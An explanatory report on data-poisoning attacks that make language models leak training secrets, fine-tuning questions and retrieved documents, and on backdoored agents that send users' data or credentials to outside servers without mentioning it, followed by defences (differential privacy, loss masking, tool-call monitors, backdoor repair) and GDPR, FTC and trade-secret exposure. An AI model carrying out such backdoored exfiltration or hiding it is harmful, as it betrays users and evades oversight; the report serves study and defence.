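Al Mamun and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the format of the target record but not the secret in it. In their experiments the attacker knows rather more. The decoys repeat the text that comes before the secret, including the victim's name, and the attacker later queries the model with the same text. In the tests with images, the attacker had a patient's medical form with only the secret missing. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, likewise describe the attack as one for extracting structured details "given known record prefixes". (Their own attack does without the prefixes and recovers some of the questions that other users contributed for fine-tuning, as the next section explains.)

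The method therefore suits someone who is targeting a particular person and lacks one detail, such as a colleague who has seen the form but not the number on it. It is much less useful for collecting strangers' secrets. Panda and colleagues' attack required less knowledge and had correspondingly lower success rates.

The data-only version also requires a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim's model. This is easy if a company announces that it has fine-tuned a public model such as Llama, because the attacker can download the same model. If the company doesn't say what it uses, the attacker has to guess, and the paper reports no runs with a mismatched surrogate.

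The training may also have made the attack easier, because the models went through the data, including each secret, 20 times. Noor and colleagues, for example, trained for three passes. Repetition can't fully explain the leaks, because the clean models were also trained for 20 passes and leaked almost nothing at the 50% threshold. But a company that trains its model for fewer passes might leak less.

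### Leaks between participants in federated learning

Direct control of training is a realistic assumption in federated learning, where several organisations or devices train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, and each participant trains it on its own records and returns the result. The server then averages the returned parameters, giving more weight to participants with more records. Hospitals could build a shared model this way without showing one another patient files.

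The averaging does offer some privacy. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested what a server could learn by analysing updates from participants training a classifier for simple sketches. From one participant's update, the server could work out which kinds of drawing that participant held, but its reconstructions looked like typical examples of each kind rather than the private originals. When it saw only an average over five or ten participants, its estimates of how many drawings of each kind they held were less accurate than assuming equal numbers.

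Loss Landscape Poisoning gets round this protection because the averaged model contains the leak. Al Mamun and colleagues simulated ten participants who each held 10,000 records and trained a model together for 80 rounds. One participant was malicious and held only decoys, so 10% of all records were poison. The attacker fully controlled their own training and could raise the loss on the decoys directly, while an honest participant's training lowered the loss on the true record.

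After the final round, between 83% and 100% of the other participants' secrets passed the 50% threshold, depending on the language model. Without the attacker, the figure was between 0% and 7%. For models that read medical forms as images, the extraction rate rose from between 1% and 9% to between 86% and 100%. (A later section covers what breach law requires after such a leak.)

Tramèr and colleagues had found a milder version of the problem when two parties each supplied half the training data. One party, the attacker, gave all its images the same label to make most of the other party's images outliers. Without this poisoning, an attacker who identified half of the other party's images would also wrongly flag 24% of images that weren't in the data. Poisoning cut that error rate to 3%. Cryptography that hides each party's data doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker follows the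 protocol and cheats only in choosing what data to supply.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested four published defences meant to help a server reject malicious updates, using GPT-2 Small and one attacker among ten participants. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates that lie closest together, kept the malicious update and rejected honest ones. FreqFed, which checks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates, failed to distinguish the malicious update from the rest. MESAS, which uses several statistical tests, rejected the attacker along with several honest participants. AlignIns, which checks whether an update points in an unusual direction, was the only defence that removed the attacker and no honest participants. The team didn't test an attacker who adapts to AlignIns.

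All four defences inspect each participant's update individually. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that protects participants from a server operator who might try to learn about their data, hides those individual updates. An operator who wants both kinds of protection may therefore have to accept less of one.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The limit that differential privacy places on a single record's influence has an exact form. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set M of possible finished models. A training method is differentially private if

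Pr(training on D gives a model in M) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in M) + δ.

When ε, the privacy budget, is small, training would have been about as likely to produce the same model without the victim's record, so an attacker can learn little about that record from the model. δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is infinite, the inequality doesn't limit what an attacker can learn.

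Developers usually get this guarantee from a method called DP-SGD. At each training step, it caps each record's influence and then adds random noise, which hides most of the remaining influence. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) cites VaultGemma, which Google trained with differential privacy throughout pre-training, as an example of the method's wide adoption.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out what the guarantee means for extraction. If κ is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without the model, their chance with the model is at most

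δ + e^ε × κ.

For a random nine-digit number and a single guess, κ is one in a billion. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the limit is about 0.002% plus δ. With 100 guesses, it is about 0.2%. The limit applies even if the attacker knows every other training record and can see the model's probabilities for each next token. Tramèr and colleagues point out that differential privacy also protects a record when the rest of the dataset is poisoned.

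Extra copies weaken the guarantee because each one adds to the budget. For a number that appears in four records, a budget of 5 per record becomes 20 in total. Even ignoring δ, the upper limit on the chance that a single guess is right is then almost 50%, and with five copies there is no limit. In practice, models may leak much less than the formula allows. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing from any of their four models at ε = 5, even when a value appeared 50 times, but they did not poison the data.

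Differential privacy also limits the poison's influence. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing how defences and attacks interact, reports a backdoor experiment on a model with 3 billion parameters. With 67 poison samples, differentially private training (DP-SGD) at ε = 8 cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.9% to 3.6%. With 673 samples, the backdoor still worked 54.7% of the time, because the protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows.

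### The signal that survived the noise

Al Mamun and colleagues applied DP-SGD to GPT-2 Small while poisoning it through direct control of training. The combination is odd, because an attacker with that much control could presumably switch off the noise that DP-SGD adds. The defence worked in the sense that the model never wrote the secret as its most likely answer at any noise level they tried.

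They then looked for traces of the pit around the secret. For each candidate number, they compared its loss with the average loss of slightly altered versions:

score = (average loss of altered versions − loss of candidate) / loss of candidate.

A high score means that the candidate lies well below its surroundings. The authors argue that clipping and noise affect the secret and its neighbours together, so the gap between them can survive even when the model no longer writes the secret. They ranked the candidates by score:

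| ε | Noise setting | Loss on unseen text | Secret's score, in standard deviations from the decoys' average | Secret's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 4.81 | −0.67 | top 100 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 4.01 | −0.59 | top 100 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 3.76 | 0.22 | top 50 |
| infinite | 0.01 | 3.20 | 1.37 | top 5 |
| infinite | 0.001 | 1.90 | 2.92 | first |
| infinite | 0.0001 | 0.71 | 17.62 | first |

Al Mamun and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the attack bypasses differential privacy as commonly deployed. The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite, and a model trained with infinite ε has no privacy guarantee to bypass, even if the developer used DP-SGD software.

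At ε = 10, the secret scored 0.67 standard deviations below the decoys' average. However the scores were distributed, at least 31% of the decoys must have scored higher than that. Because the secret still ranked in the top 100, the list can have held no more than about 320 decoys. Picking 100 numbers at random from a list that short would find the secret almost a third of the time without any model, so the ranking is weak evidence of a leak. A real attacker would begin with up to a billion candidates.

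The attacker must also be able to submit their own text and learn the probability the model assigns to it. Anyone can do this with a model they have downloaded, but Furukawa and Oprea note that proprietary models often return only generated text.

A company that holds the real numbers can use the same test defensively, by checking whether its model gives them a suspiciously high probability. This would have exposed the models that Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned without DP-SGD, but the test would not expose every leak. Che and colleagues prove that whoever controls training can build a model that treats the victim's record normally but outputs the secret after a hidden trigger. They demonstrated this with language models of more than a billion parameters, which passed the usual audits.

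A stronger argument against relying on DP-SGD is that its noise can make the model much worse. At ε = 10, the poisoned model's loss on unseen text was 4.81, a perplexity of about 123, compared with about 2 at the lowest noise setting. The clean model did almost as badly, so the damage came from the noise rather than the poison. A developer who saw these results would be tempted to reduce the noise until DP-SGD did little more than clip gradients. Noor and colleagues found that clipping alone isn't dependable. Without it, half the values leaked at ten repetitions in both Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Clipping raised that number to 50 for Llama but only to 20 for Gemma.

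However, the loss of accuracy varies a lot with the model and the task. In the backdoor experiment reported in *Amulet*, training at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, from about 96%. At this ε, an attacker with 100 guesses at a random nine-digit number in a single record would succeed with a probability of at most 0.03% plus δ, no matter how they had poisoned the other records.

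## Poisoned fine-tuning that gives away private prompts and files

The attacks on identity numbers work best for someone who already knows most of a victim's record. An outsider who wants a company's fine-tuning data may know only its subject, such as solving mathematics problems. Furukawa and Oprea found that such an outsider can still recover questions that other users contributed by adding some poisoned conversations to the data.

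To get conversations for fine-tuning, some companies invite the public to submit full transcripts, and others keep the conversations people have with their chatbots. The questions are often more valuable than the answers because, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, anyone with a good question can easily get an answer from a capable model. The questions may also contain information about the users or their work.

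### How the poison brings out other people's questions

A fine-tuning record pairs a question x with an answer y. If the developer computes the loss over the whole record, the loss is

−log P(x) − log P(y | x).

The first term falls as the model gives the question a higher probability, so training makes the model memorise questions as well as answers. Chatbot users rarely see the memorised questions, because they supply the question themselves and the model writes only what comes after it.

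Furukawa and Oprea's attacker contributes an ordinary question with its answer, plus a poison sample in which someone asks for a question on that topic and the answer is the same question. After training on enough poison samples, the model answers such requests with questions like those in its training data. The requests differ only in topic, so a model that has learned to answer a few of them can also answer requests on other topics, where the questions it has memorised came from other people.

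This explanation is a hypothesis, but the experiments fit it. In tests with one model, the attack reproduced training questions more closely when their topics were similar to the poisoned ones. Poisoning the five topics most similar to the rest of a reference collection also worked better than poisoning the five least similar.

The attacker doesn't need to know which base model the company uses. They prepare the attack on a small surrogate model with older public datasets, then query the finished model using a list of 416 topics in mathematics and coding. They send more queries on topics where the surrogate predicts the outputs poorly, since any model could generate the predictable ones. Favouring these topics helped only slightly.

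### Leakage with 50 and 100 poison samples

Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four models on 5,040 benign records from either OpenMathInstruct-2, a mathematics dataset, or AceReason, which covers mathematics and code. By default they added 100 poison samples, about 2% of the records. That count appears to leave out the ordinary records the attacker adds alongside the poison, so the attacker's share of the data may be closer to 4%.

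They then sampled an average of 100 outputs per topic. An output counted as a near-verbatim copy if its similarity to a training question, measured by the number of single-character edits between them, was above 0.80 for the mathematics data or 0.75 for AceReason. The attacker's own questions didn't count. The models gave away these shares of the other questions:

| Model | Data | No poison | 50 poison samples | 100 poison samples | 100 poison samples, chat only |
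|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.84% | 4.55% | 6.48% | 2.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 2.31% | 2.79% | 2.77% | 2.50% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Mathematics | 1.85% | 3.15% | 4.47% | 2.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics | 2.38% | 8.84% | 8.44% | 3.49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics and code | 1.19% | 0.84% | 1.28% | 1.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics and code | 1.90% | 5.85% | 6.07% | 2.14% |
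| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Mathematics and code | 1.21% | 5.97% | 5.53% | 1.87% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics and code | 1.84% | 2.28% | 2.59% | 2.76% |

With 50 poison samples, the leak rate for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics rose from 2.38% to 8.84% (roughly 120 questions to 440). On mathematics and code, it rose from 1.90% to 5.85% for Llama-3.1-8B and almost fivefold for Mistral. But Qwen2.5-7B leaked less on mathematics and code with 50 poison samples than with none, and Llama's rate barely changed on mathematics. For Llama on mathematics with 100 samples, the paper gives 2.77% in one place and 3.18% in another, so differences of half a percentage point are too small to be informative.

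Every model also leaked questions when fine-tuned without poisoned data. Before fine-tuning, the models reproduced at most 0.51% of the questions, so ordinary fine-tuning caused most of this leakage. A company that fine-tunes only on clean data may still leak 1% to 2% of the questions.

Attackers who collect more outputs can steal more questions. With an average of 1,000 outputs per topic, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics reached 19.31%. Adding clean data to the training set didn't lower the rate. With 100 poison samples, this model's rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 records to 10,000, so the number of stolen questions more than quadrupled. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poison samples matters more than their share of the data.

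The last column of the table is for an attacker who can only chat with a hosted model and can't write the answers. The attacker asks the model for a question on a topic, then asks it that question in a new conversation, and the company keeps both conversations. This increased leakage in all eight cases, but usually by less than submitting full records did. The attacker who submitted full records had the advantage of using questions from the same dataset as the victims', which few outsiders could do. The chat-only attacker had to use questions that a chatbot made up, so the lower figures may be the better guide to a real attack.

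The data were mathematics and coding problems, not private conversations, and a near-verbatim copy can get the most sensitive detail wrong. In one match that Furukawa and Oprea published, the model reproduced a long coding exercise almost word for word but changed the values in its second example. If those values had been a phone number, the attacker would have got the wrong number. The results are therefore better evidence that an attacker could steal a collection of questions than that they could learn personal details. (The next section explains when trade secret law protects such a collection.)

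Poisoning also added little to the attacker's ability to copy the model. Furukawa and Oprea paired extracted questions with the target model's answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the pairs to imitate the target. On a 100-point measure of word overlap with reference answers, the imitation scored 31.0 with poisoning and 30.3 without it, compared with 32.5 for the target. They selected the extracted questions by comparing them with the real training questions, which an attacker couldn't do.

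### Leaving the questions out of the loss

A developer can drop the first term of the loss, −log P(x), and train the model only to produce the answers. Training on ordinary records then no longer pushes the model to memorise their questions. Furukawa and Oprea tried this with two models on both datasets. Near-verbatim leakage from the poisoned models fell from 1.28–6.48% to 0.38–1.70%. In three of the four cases, poisoning still increased leakage slightly, perhaps because answers often restate part of the question.

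Sources differ on how common the setting that leaks more is. Zhang and colleagues report that it is the default in several open-source training frameworks, including the widely used Hugging Face TRL. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, describes training only on the model's side of the conversation as the conventional method. A company that accepts users' conversations can check its own setting, and changing it is far easier than training with differential privacy.

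### Why filters missed the poison

Furukawa and Oprea also tried to find the poison samples with three anomaly detectors and with a language model acting as a judge. The best F1 score was 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1. F1 combines recall (the share of poison samples caught) with precision (the share of flagged records that are poison). The detector with that score caught about 39% of the poison, and 63% of the records it flagged were clean. At that rate it would leave about 61 of 100 poison samples in the data, and 50 were enough for most of the increases in the table.

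Half of the ten configurations tested caught no poison. The judge's instructions told it to check each record for safety, privacy and whether it helped with solving mathematics or coding problems, but it caught only 4% of the poison. The poison samples contain sensible questions on the right subject, so such filters find little to flag.

A simpler check, counting repeated requests, might have worked better than the anomaly detectors. The poison covered only five topics and used fixed wording, so the same five requests recurred with different answers. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate text before running the detectors, which also removed this clue. An attacker who expected this check could vary the wording.

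### A base model that steals from whoever fine-tunes it

Zhang and colleagues studied an attack in which the fine-tuning data are clean but the base model is poisoned. The publisher of an open model trains it to respond to a secret instruction with a question from its training data. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private questions and releases it as a chatbot. The publisher then sends the chatbot the secret instruction and receives the company's questions. In the NIST taxonomy, this is model poisoning.

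The tampered model outputs the company's questions rather than the ones the publisher used because the backdoor gives access to whatever user questions the model has learned to predict. Zhang and colleagues compared the words the model predicted after "Please" in an answer with those it predicted after "Please" in a user's question. The KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 in a model with no backdoor and 0.11 in the tampered one.

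They fine-tuned tampered models on 5,000 records at a time. Without knowing how the private questions began, they recovered up to 76.3% of them word for word. When they knew every opening word and how many questions began with each, they recovered 94.9% from a model with 32 billion parameters.

Furukawa and Oprea reran the attack and got far lower rates, between 0.2% and 4.5% on their two datasets. Several differences help to explain this:

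| | Zhang and colleagues | Furukawa and Oprea |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs sampled | 2,000 per opening word | 100 per topic, on average |
| Passes through the fine-tuning data | 5 | 3 |
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
| Average question length | 12 tokens in the finance data | 64 and 170 tokens |

Short questions are easier to reproduce exactly, and extra training passes strengthen memorisation, so both raise success rates. However, Zhang and colleagues count only exact copies as successes, which lowers their rates.

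Question length can't be the whole explanation, however. Furukawa and Oprea also ran the attack on the finance data, where it recovered only 1.0% to 5.7% of the questions. The number of outputs can't be the whole explanation either. Furukawa and Oprea used about 20,000 outputs on the finance data, while Zhang and colleagues recovered 39.6% of another dataset from a 7-billion-parameter model with just 15,000, although they apparently knew the opening words.

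In their rerun on that data, both tampered Qwen models leaked less than their untampered versions, so the rerun may not have reproduced the attack at full strength. The rerun is therefore weak evidence for their claim that a few contributed records can cause more leakage than a malicious publisher can.

Leaving the questions out of the loss stopped this attack almost entirely. Differential privacy stopped it too, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to at most 4.6%, even with a loose privacy budget of ε = 100. More fine-tuning on clean data made the leakage worse, because the model memorised that data better.

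A company that suspects tampering could also ask its model for training questions and see whether it reveals them. Zhang and colleagues found that a reworded request drew 26.7% of the questions out of a tampered model, compared with 4.6% for an untampered one. But when they used a meaningless phrase as the trigger, the reworded request drew out only 6.2%, while the phrase itself drew out 35.9%. Downloading base models only from trusted publishers reduces the risk more directly.

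### Agents that leak what they handle

Poisoning can also expose information that was never in the training data, such as a document a model reads while answering a question. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024), researchers poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model. The model then gave away documents its software had retrieved, with an average verbatim extraction rate of 94.1% across four datasets.

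An agent can send such information to the attacker by itself. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents on records of completed tasks. In the poisoned records, an agent saw a trigger and sent the user's data to an outside server before continuing its task. In a simulated retail service, 100 poisoned records, 2.5% of the total, caused leaks in 97% of test tasks. With 80 the rate was 1%, and with 40 it was zero. In simulated web browsing, the rate was 99% with 454 poisoned records, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

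The poisoned agents completed as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a company that measured only completed tasks would see nothing wrong. Both settings gave the agent a way to send data out. If a company blocks outside connections, the attacker would need another channel that the company allows, such as email.

An attacker can also poison training data without submitting any records. Companies often have a strong "teacher" agent perform tasks and then train a cheaper agent on the recordings. If the teacher visits a web page or uses a tool that the attacker controls, instructions planted there can make it leak data. This is prompt injection, and it becomes data poisoning when the developer trains the cheaper agent on the recording. After training on such recordings, the cheaper agent followed the planted instructions in 100% of retail tasks, up from 17%, and in 92% of web tasks,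 up from 41%.

Boisvert and colleagues screened the training records with four guardrail models, which are built to detect harmful text. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned records, but one caught 69% of the recordings from compromised web pages, with no false positives. By the team's count, that would leave 372 of 1,242 poison samples. The attack barely worked with 225 samples and worked almost every time with 454, so filtering might have weakened it considerably. The team didn't retrain on the filtered data to check.

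Further clean training did not remove the backdoor. After training on thousands of clean records, agents still leaked data in more than 90% of tasks in a simulated airline service and in all web tasks, although 25% to 50% of their earlier training data was poisoned. In another test, the team took an agent trained on 5% poisoned data and rewarded it for completing tasks. It completed more of them but still leaked data 99.6% of the time, because it could do so and still earn the reward.

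### Checking actions and repairing the model

A company can also check what an agent does. In *SilentCall*, a publisher's poisoned agent uploaded the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. This happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test the agent's replies never mentioned the upload. The researchers built a monitor that inspects every tool call before it runs. A small classifier picks out suspicious calls, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls.

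Two guardrails that Boisvert and colleagues ran alongside their agents barely reduced the leaks. The *SilentCall* monitor may have done better because it compares each call with the user's request, but its task was also easier, since every malicious call contained the same upload command. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a leak through a tool that the agent normally uses.

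A company that suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can try to repair the model. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the later training removed almost all the rest.

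The repair was less reliable when an attacker had planted several backdoors at once. The first step erased only about 36% of these backdoors, though the later training again removed most of the rest. Huang and colleagues examined the internals of one repaired model and found traces of the original trigger, even though the agent no longer acted on it.

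## Legal exposure when a poisoned model leaks data

An online furniture shop fine-tunes its customer-service model on past chats. In one chat, a customer, Ana, gave her name, address and bank account number to get a refund. Another customer opened a few dozen chats designed to teach the model to answer requests for sample questions with questions from its training data. After the next round of fine-tuning, he asks for a typical refund question, and the model gives him Ana's message.

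The incident is invented, and no court or regulator appears to have decided a case in which data poisoning caused a leak. Lawyers would have to argue from rules written for hacked databases and misdirected letters.

### Whether the shop has had a breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here the controller is the shop. Article 4 defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, by accident or unlawfully, to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data.

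A stranger has Ana's bank details, and the definition of a breach covers accidental disclosures as well as attacks. The shop would therefore have a weak argument if it said that the chatbot answers anyone who writes to it, so nobody broke in. If the shop had found the poison before anyone extracted a message, it would have had a dangerous weakness in its system but probably not yet a breach, unless it had already published the model for download and couldn't know what people had got out of it.

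The model itself may also contain Ana's data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them. The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting the data directly and the likelihood of someone obtaining them through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The assessment must cover all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

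The shop's model fails this test because an ordinary request was enough to make it reveal the account number. It would fail even if it had got a digit wrong, since the EDPB counts inaccurate personal data too.

The shop might instead have tested an earlier version, extracted nothing and declared the model anonymous. That result is weak evidence about the new version, because poison in a later round of fine-tuning can make the same records easy to extract. A company that keeps retraining on customers' chats would have to test every version, but Che and colleagues showed that a backdoor can pass the usual audits.

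If the model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to storing and sharing the model as well as to its answers. Deleting Ana's chat from the training file would not be enough. Under Article 58, an authority can order personal data to be erased or ban their use. The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind courts.

### Whether an outside attack excuses the shop

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the kind of data involved. The shop would say it was the victim of an attack. Bulgaria's revenue agency said the same after hackers published data on more than six million people in 2019. One of the people affected sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared somebody might misuse her data or blackmail her. Her case, C-340/21, reached the Court of Justice of the EU.

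The court held that a breach does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage risks, not eliminate them. A controller must have the chance to show that its measures were appropriate, but it bears the burden of proof. National judges must identify the risks and then examine whether the actual measures suited them, rather than accept the controller's account of what it intended. The court's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), adds that a controller may have to pay compensation even when criminals caused the disclosure, unless it proves that it is in no way responsible for the damage.

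The shop's legal exposure would depend largely on which precautions it had skipped. It could defend its failure to spot the poison, since the best filter that Furukawa and Oprea tried missed most of the poison samples. But poor filters make other precautions more important. The shop could have removed account numbers before fine-tuning, as a model doesn't need Ana's number to learn how refunds work. It could also have trained the model only on the answers, which greatly reduced leakage in the experiments. Both steps would have cost the shop little, and a judge would probably want to know why it took neither. The shop could more easily justify not using differential privacy, which can make a model less accurate.

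If the shop hired another company to fine-tune the model, that company is normally a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. Article 32 also applies to it, and it must tell the shop about a breach without undue delay.

### Seventy-two hours, for now

Under Article 33, the shop must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It doesn't have to do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the shop to tell Ana.

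Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If somebody sends the shop a screenshot of Ana's message, the shop can search its training data for the text, and a match should give it that certainty within hours. Finding the poison may take weeks. The shop can't wait that long to report the breach, but Article 33 allows it to supply the details in stages.

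The European Commission proposed looser rules on reporting data breaches in November 2025, as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several EU laws. According to LexBlog (2025), controllers would have 96 hours to notify the authority, and would have to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

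None of this is law yet. EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the day the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position includes the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can start only after the European Parliament has settled its own position. On 17 November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

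The higher threshold would matter more to Ana than the extra day. Today the shop would almost certainly have to report the leak, because a stranger who has a name, an address and an account number can attempt fraud. Under the proposal, the shop might decide that one account number does not create a high risk, and then it would not have to tell the authority or Ana. It would still have to keep a record, at least under a May draft by the Council of the EU (2026). The disadvantage of not reporting a single leaked message is that it may be the first sign that someone is extracting thousands.

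White reports that the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not always count as personal merely because somebody could use them to identify a person. This change might have made it easier for a company to argue that its model's parameters fall outside the GDPR, but the governments rejected it too.

### Compensation and fines

Under Article 82, Ana can claim compensation for damage caused by a GDPR infringement, including distress. In C-340/21, the court accepted that fear of future misuse can be damage, but national judges must check that the fear is well founded. Individual sums tend to be small. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for the mere loss of control over the data. If the attacker had extracted 10,000 customers' messages, compensation at that rate would total €1 million.

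Customers whose messages the model memorised but never revealed have a weaker claim. In a 2024 case against the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn, an employee gave a customer's documents to the wrong person, who returned them without reading them. The Court of Justice held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough for compensation. The shop could rely on that ruling only if its logs were complete enough to show what its chatbot told people.

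Article 83 of the GDPR sets two tiers of fines. The maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties on security and notification, and €20 million or 4% for breaching the basic principles. With a turnover of €2 billion, the shop would face a maximum of €40 million or €80 million, depending on the tier.

Poor security can fall into either tier, because it may infringe both Article 32 and the principle of confidentiality in Article 5. The shop would also be in the higher tier if it had no legal basis for training on the chats in the first place, with or without an attack. But an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and it must consider how many people the breach affected and what the controller did to limit the harm. One leaked message would not bring a fine near the maximum. (The EU AI Act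 and product liability law, covered in a later section, may add to the shop's exposure.)

### The Federal Trade Commission and deleted models

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices data security at most companies, though not at banks, under a 1914 statute that prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC can treat careless data security as an unfair practice.

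Leaking a single account number might not be a substantial injury, but a model that could leak thousands would probably count as likely to cause one. Deception would be easier to prove if the shop had promised to keep chats confidential or not to train on them. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this statute. Instead, it obtains an order, and it can then seek a fine of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

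Several FTC orders have required companies to delete models. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos, to settle allegations that it had misled users about how it used the photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In both cases the company had obtained or used the data improperly, so they would be weaker precedents for deletion if the shop had collected its chats honestly but secured them badly. Both cases were also settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could require deletion.

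Deleting the model would at least suit the problem, since a memorised message stays in the model after the shop deletes the chat. An order to delete is also precise, which matters because in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD, finding its demand for a "reasonable" security programme too vague to enforce.

The FTC has confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safeguards and privacy policies, among other things. A subpoena demands information and is not a finding that a company broke the law.

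### American rules on notice

Every US state has its own breach notification law. California's applies when somebody acquires, without authorisation, the kinds of computerised personal data it lists. A name with a bank account number counts only if the leak also includes any code or password needed to get into the account. If Ana lived in California, the shop would probably not have to notify her of a leak that it would have to report in Europe. The shop would have to notify her if she had typed her email address and her password for its website into the chat. Californians can also sue larger businesses over some leaks caused by poor security, for roughly $100 to $800 per person per incident, without proving a financial loss.

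If a hospital's or health insurer's model leaked health data, the leak would fall under HIPAA, the main US federal health privacy law. HIPAA presumes a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many health apps that HIPAA does not.

| Rules | When notice is due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any personal data breach, unless a risk is unlikely | 72 hours for the authority, where feasible; "without undue delay" for the person, if the risk is high |
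| California | Unauthorised acquisition of listed kinds of data | 30 days for the person; the attorney general within another 15 days if more than 500 residents are affected |
| HIPAA | Improper disclosure of health information, unless compromise is improbable | 60 days for the person; the federal health department by the same deadline if 500 or more people are affected |
| FTC health rule | Unauthorised acquisition of data from a personal health record | 60 days for the person; the FTC at the same time if 500 or more people are affected |

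### Leaked business secrets

The same attack could reveal commercial information, such as the collection of customer questions that made the shop's model useful. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act have similar tests. The information must be secret and commercially valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A collection can qualify even though each customer knows their own question.

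Both laws allow reverse engineering, so the attacker might argue that he only studied a product open to the public. That defence looks weak if he first poisoned the product to make it leak its contents. An American appeals court also took a broad view of improper means in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), where a competitor's bot had copied insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that taking enough of them to reconstruct the database could still be misappropriation. An attacker who extracts only a few percent of the shop's questions would have a better argument that he did not take the collection.

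It is more doubtful that the shop took reasonable steps, because it trained the model on text from strangers and then let strangers query it. In the shop's favour, the law does not require perfect secrecy. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant to learn about a secret process, and the court did not expect DuPont to have put a roof over the building site. But a roof would have been expensive, whereas training only on the answers costs little, and the attack is now public knowledge.

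Accepting untrusted contributions therefore probably doesn't forfeit protection by itself, but it raises the standard for the shop's other precautions. The shop would have a reasonable case if it screened contributions, limited repeated queries and tested for leaks. If it put valuable secrets into a public chatbot without any such measures, it could lose protection even against a deliberate thief.

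Business customers can also lose trade secrets. Suppose a hotel chain had typed its unannounced expansion plans into the chat. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a trade secret to someone with no duty of confidentiality loses the property right in it. If the shop's terms let it train on chats and promised no confidentiality, the chain may have lost its trade secret before the attacker obtained the plans.

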